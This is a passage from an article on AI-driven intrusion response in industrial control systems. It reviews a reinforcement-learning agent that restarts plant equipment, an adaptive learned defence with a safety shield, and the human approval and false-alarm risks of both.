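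The guidance is voluntary and leaves most of the difficult choices to the owner. It sets no acceptable false-alarm rate and no minimum time for a person to intervene. It recommends thresholds for leaving AI control but gives no values for them, and it does not explain how the AI should regain control afterwards. The lack of numbers is understandable, because a tank and a power grid would need different ones. But an owner could log everything and appoint a human reviewer, and still give that reviewer only three minutes to prevent an overflow.

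The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office computing. They are unusually firm that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments.

### An agent that restarts a live process

Some researchers want software to choose the response. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent at KTH in Stockholm to decide when to restart parts of a plant after an intrusion. They built a software copy of a network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks.

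Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts. One covers traffic between the network's subnets, three cover traffic between each supervisory computer and the business network, and two cover traffic between each PLC and the supervisory network. The agent can reset one supervisory computer, one tank's process, or everything, or it can do nothing. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its login details and network address, which can briefly interrupt the plant.

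Le and Stadler recorded traffic for 40,000 periods, or 14 days, while attacking the copy. A full model of how traffic depends on the state of the network would have needed about 100 million observations, so they modelled only how traffic depends on the attacker's current action. They then used this model in a faster simulator to train the agent by reinforcement learning.

The agent minimises a total penalty. Each tank the attacker has tampered with adds 10 points per period, resetting a tank's process adds 3, and resetting everything adds 12. The best version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them with each set of counts. In 20 test runs on the copy against each of three attack strategies, its penalties were close to those of an ideal agent that could see everything the attacker did. It also did better than versions that received only the recent counts.

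It is harder to tell how the agent would behave on a plant that is rarely attacked, because each run lasted 50 minutes and included an attacker. With one attack a year, about one 50-minute period in 10,500 would include the start of an attack. Le and Stadler report total costs, but not how often the agent would restart a healthy plant over months of normal operation.

The costs also affect how readily software restarts equipment. A simple threshold strategy, used for comparison, resets a tank's process when the expected cost of tampering exceeds the 3-point cost of a reset. Since tampering costs 10 points, the strategy triggers a reset when the estimated probability of tampering passes 30%. An estimate based on the assumption that an attacker is always present will reach 30% much sooner than one that starts from a single attack a year.

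Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent's near-ideal results depend on knowing how the attacker behaves, because it uses a model of that behaviour to update its guesses. Le and Stadler did not test the agent on other networks or against other kinds of attack. They leave operational safety to future work and next plan to try the approach on an industrial testbed with safety constraints.

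Pogorelec suggests that a plant could show operators the probability that an intruder has taken over each machine, without using the automatic restarts. Given the uncertainty about false restarts, the probabilities seem more useful to a plant today than the restarts.

### A second learned system in the response path

The case for a learned response system is that it can combine weak signals faster than a person and more flexibly than a fixed threshold. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, tested one in a simulation of a factory with 74 connected devices. It chooses among defensive measures such as closer monitoring, stricter logins and decoy files. The results cover 1,000 simulated attacks:

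| Defence | Attacks that affected the process | Average time to detection | Average time to containment | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing fixed controls | 24.7% | 196 minutes | 310 minutes | 9 |
| Stronger fixed controls | 13.1% | 134 minutes | 220 minutes | 13 |
| Threshold rules | 7.1% | 86 minutes | 145 minutes | 22 |
| Learned system | 3.3% | 51 minutes | 90 minutes | 11 |

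The learned system produced half as many false positives as the threshold rules and stopped more attacks. But the simulation assumed reliable data and training on representative attacks, and a real plant may have neither. The system's average containment time of 90 minutes would also be too long for a tank that can overflow in 15, so the system could not replace automatic protection of the process.

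A second learned system can repeat the first one's mistakes, which is one argument against using it. If the tank's owner trained both on the same recordings, one faulty flow meter could cause errors in both. Giving the systems different inputs reduces this risk. Le and Stadler's agent reads only packet counts, so a faulty level sensor would not directly affect it. However, if a retrained controller started sending more messages, the agent might mistake the extra traffic for an intrusion and restart a healthy process.

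The second system's outputs can also change who may give commands. If it tightened access after an odd login, it could lock out the engineer who came to fix the plant. An intruder who learned what triggers a restart could cause one without sending a command to the PLC. Ghanem acknowledges that attackers may adapt to an adaptive defence, and suggests randomising it and testing it against simulated adversaries.

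Ghanem's design limits these risks by separating the recommendation from its execution. A safety shield, which the learned system cannot change, checks every proposed action. High-impact actions need a person's approval unless the owner has authorised them in advance for a specific emergency. Each permitted action has a maximum duration and a procedure for undoing it. Ghanem recommends starting with advice only, then automating harmless steps such as extra logging.

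A second learned system seems worth having to gather evidence and choose minor, reversible responses, such as increasing logging or delaying an unusual setpoint while the filter checks a second level sensor. Closing the inlet valve before an overflow is better left to a fixed rule that engineers can test completely. A person should approve any PLC restart, at least until the owner has tested what the valve and pump do during one. If the valve stays open while the PLC is down, a two-minute restart with the level at 4.4 metres would overflow the tank.
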